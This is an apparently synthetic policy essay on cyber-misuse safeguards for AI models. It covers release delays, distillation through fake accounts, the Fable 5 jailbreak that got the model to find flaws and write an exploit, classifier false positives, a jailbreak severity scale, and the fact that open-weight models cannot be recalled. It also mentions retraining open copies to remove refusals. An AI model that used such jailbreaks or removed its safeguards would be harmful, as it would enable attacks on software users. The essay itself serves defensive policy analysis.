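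Open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking by a few months, so a closed model's safeguards delay misuse. If they prevent $5 million of losses a month until an equally capable open model appears five months later, the delay is worth $25 million, even if nobody uses it to improve their defences.

The five-month delay is more valuable if defenders use it to fix flaws. If they fix 10% of the remaining exploitable flaws each month, 59% will be left after five months. Attackers who then get the open model will find fewer ways in, and losses might start at about $3 million a month instead of $5 million. An organisation that fixes nothing benefits only from the delay itself.

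ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying defenders have "a narrowing window to prepare". In July 2026, OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, which gave defenders an advantage. Within two months it released Astra, which could do both. A developer should therefore estimate how long a delay will last before claiming credit for it, and revise the estimate when a competitor releases a new model.

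Criminals can also reach the closed model through stolen keys or illegal resellers. The account checks that catch them also help against *distillation*, in which someone trains a new model on a closed model's answers. Anthropic says distillers often use thousands of fake accounts, and the copied abilities may end up in a model without adequate safeguards. Weak account checks could therefore make those abilities available without adequate safeguards sooner.

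### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

The clearest recent case of a developer changing access to a model after a safeguard failure is Anthropic's Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make it identify software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from finding, and in one case it wrote code that demonstrated an exploit.

On 12 June, after learning of this, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

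The evidence for the withdrawal looks weak. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small, older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but others agreed. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the controls. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had read the research, described what Fable 5 did as ordinary defensive work.

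Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases if the same standard applied to every developer. That seems right, since every advanced model probably has at least one. A better test would be whether a jailbreak gives attackers something substantial that they could not get elsewhere.

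The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic relaxed its cyber safeguards on 1 September with Fable 5.1, which lets anyone look for flaws in source code but still blocks exploit-writing. The company expected users of its coding tool to see about 60% fewer interruptions from these safeguards. Part of this reduction came from allowing work that Anthropic used to block, not from a more accurate classifier.

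Some evidence supported the change. The classifiers flagged all the harmful examples in one of Anthropic's tests, and outside testers had not found a critical jailbreak. However, the announcement included no figures for actual misuse since June. Anthropic was also responding to customer complaints, so outsiders cannot tell how much the safety evidence influenced the decision.

It is still sensible to start with strict safeguards and loosen them later. If a safeguard proves unnecessarily strict, the developer can relax it and honest users will have lost some time, whereas some of the harm from an inadequate safeguard may be permanent. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that a broad biology classifier let the company release Fable 5 weeks or months earlier than if it had waited for a precise one.

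### Finding misuse after release

A developer can estimate how common misuse is by examining a random sample of conversations, but misuse may be too rare for this to work well. If 1 request in 100,000 is malicious, a sample of a million would contain about ten malicious requests. Chance alone could make that five or eighteen, so the sample might not reveal a fall in misuse of a third.

Finding the malicious requests that the classifier missed is even harder. In the earlier example, 500 remain among nearly a billion requests that it did not flag. A random sample of a million unflagged requests would have a 61% chance of containing none of them. Developers therefore also need to plant test requests to see how many the classifier catches, and to learn from people outside the company who notice the resulting crimes.

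Privacy also limits sampling. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI estimated how often the model would break its content rules by having it answer past ChatGPT conversations, but used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. This is reasonable, but criminals may be especially likely to opt out. Anthropic required customers to let it keep Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks. Under a later scheme, business customers can keep the data on their own cloud systems and, by default, do any human review themselves. This protects confidential work but relies on customers to investigate their own staff.

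Outside researchers find some failures first, but reporting them can be difficult. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that developers listen but dispute how serious a finding is and set their own deadlines for fixing it. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers, so researchers without its contacts may well find reporting harder.

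Companies also need a common way to describe a failure before they can act on each other's warnings. Anthropic has been drafting a proposed scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easy it is to find. The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the last. Reviewers can raise the level if the scores seem to understate the risk, but cannot lower it.

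A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new scores zero, regardless of its other features. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would be harmless today because every scanner can detect Log4Shell. This scoring is a sensible way to decide which failure to fix first. It is weaker as a limit on total harm because its baseline moves, and each newly available tool lowers the score of the next jailbreak.

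Technical findings do not measure losses, so developers would still have to match their records with those of banks and police. Companies could also warn each other about banned fraud rings, which can otherwise continue simply by opening an account with a competitor.

### Deciding in advance when to tighten or withdraw

A developer that waits for bad news before deciding how to respond will make the decision while customers, investors and officials are all pressing for different answers. It can avoid some of this by fixing its responses before release. For a model with a limit of $10 million a year in added losses, the rules might look like this, with all the numbers invented:

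| Indicator | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | One that lets novices build working exploits still works after 48 hours | Suspend exploit-related help for unverified users |
| Planted test requests | The safeguards miss more than 10% for two weeks | Return to the previous, stricter settings |
| Losses that banks and police link to the model | $250,000 in three months | Restrict the abilities involved and redo the loss estimate |
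| Repeated failure of these measures | Two restrictions in a row do not bring the indicator back below its trigger | Withdraw the model |
| False positives | Security workers report more than 5% of sampled sessions wrongly interrupted, while test results stay good | Test narrower settings on a small group |

The $250,000 trigger is far below the annual limit because investigators will miss most cases. If they link only a tenth of the actual losses to the model, finding $250,000 in three months implies total losses of $10 million a year. The last row matters because a policy that can only become stricter will eventually make the model useless to many honest people.

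Developers already use some triggers for restricting individual accounts. OpenAI's developer documentation says the company may temporarily limit access if suspicious cyber activity reaches certain thresholds. Keeping those thresholds secret makes sense, since attackers could otherwise stay just below them. Developers have much less reason to be secretive about when they would restrict or withdraw a whole model.

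OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it would let more people use Astra's advanced cyber abilities once it was confident of "the right calibration". A gradual release is a good way to learn about false positives and misuse before they become widespread. But unless the company defines "the right calibration" in advance, it can expand access whenever it likes and say the condition was met.

Withdrawing a model also has drawbacks. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor, told Scientific American that banks and other critical organisations should be using the best AI to scan their own systems, and that cutting off allies could make the United States less safe. A developer could reduce the damage by letting verified defenders keep their access when it suspends public access. In June, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations before it restored Fable 5 to the public.

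### Why open weights cannot be recalled

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because every request passed through computers that it or its partners controlled. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has a complete working copy. The developer can delete the original files, change the licence or ask websites to stop hosting the model, but this doesn't affect the copies people have already downloaded, which they can pass on.

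The copies also lack most of the other layers of protection. When a copy runs on a criminal's computer, the developer cannot see requests, close accounts or install a better classifier. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but the owner of a copy can retrain it to remove the refusals. A safer new version helps only if users switch to it, and someone using the old version for crime has no reason to.

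Suppose a newly released model enables $2 million of theft a month. If the model is closed and its developer discovers the theft after three months and withdraws the model, the losses come to $6 million, provided the thieves do not find a substitute. If the model is open and stays useful to criminals for three years, the losses could reach $72 million, though better defences might reduce them.

A developer therefore has to test an open-weight model before release as if attackers had already removed its safeguards, and count the harm over the model's whole useful life. It also has to allow for tools that do not exist yet. ARTEX, for instance, made existing models more useful for intrusion after their release. The same reasoning applies to a closed model if someone steals its weights, which is why OpenAI encrypts its stored copies of Astra and restricts access to them.
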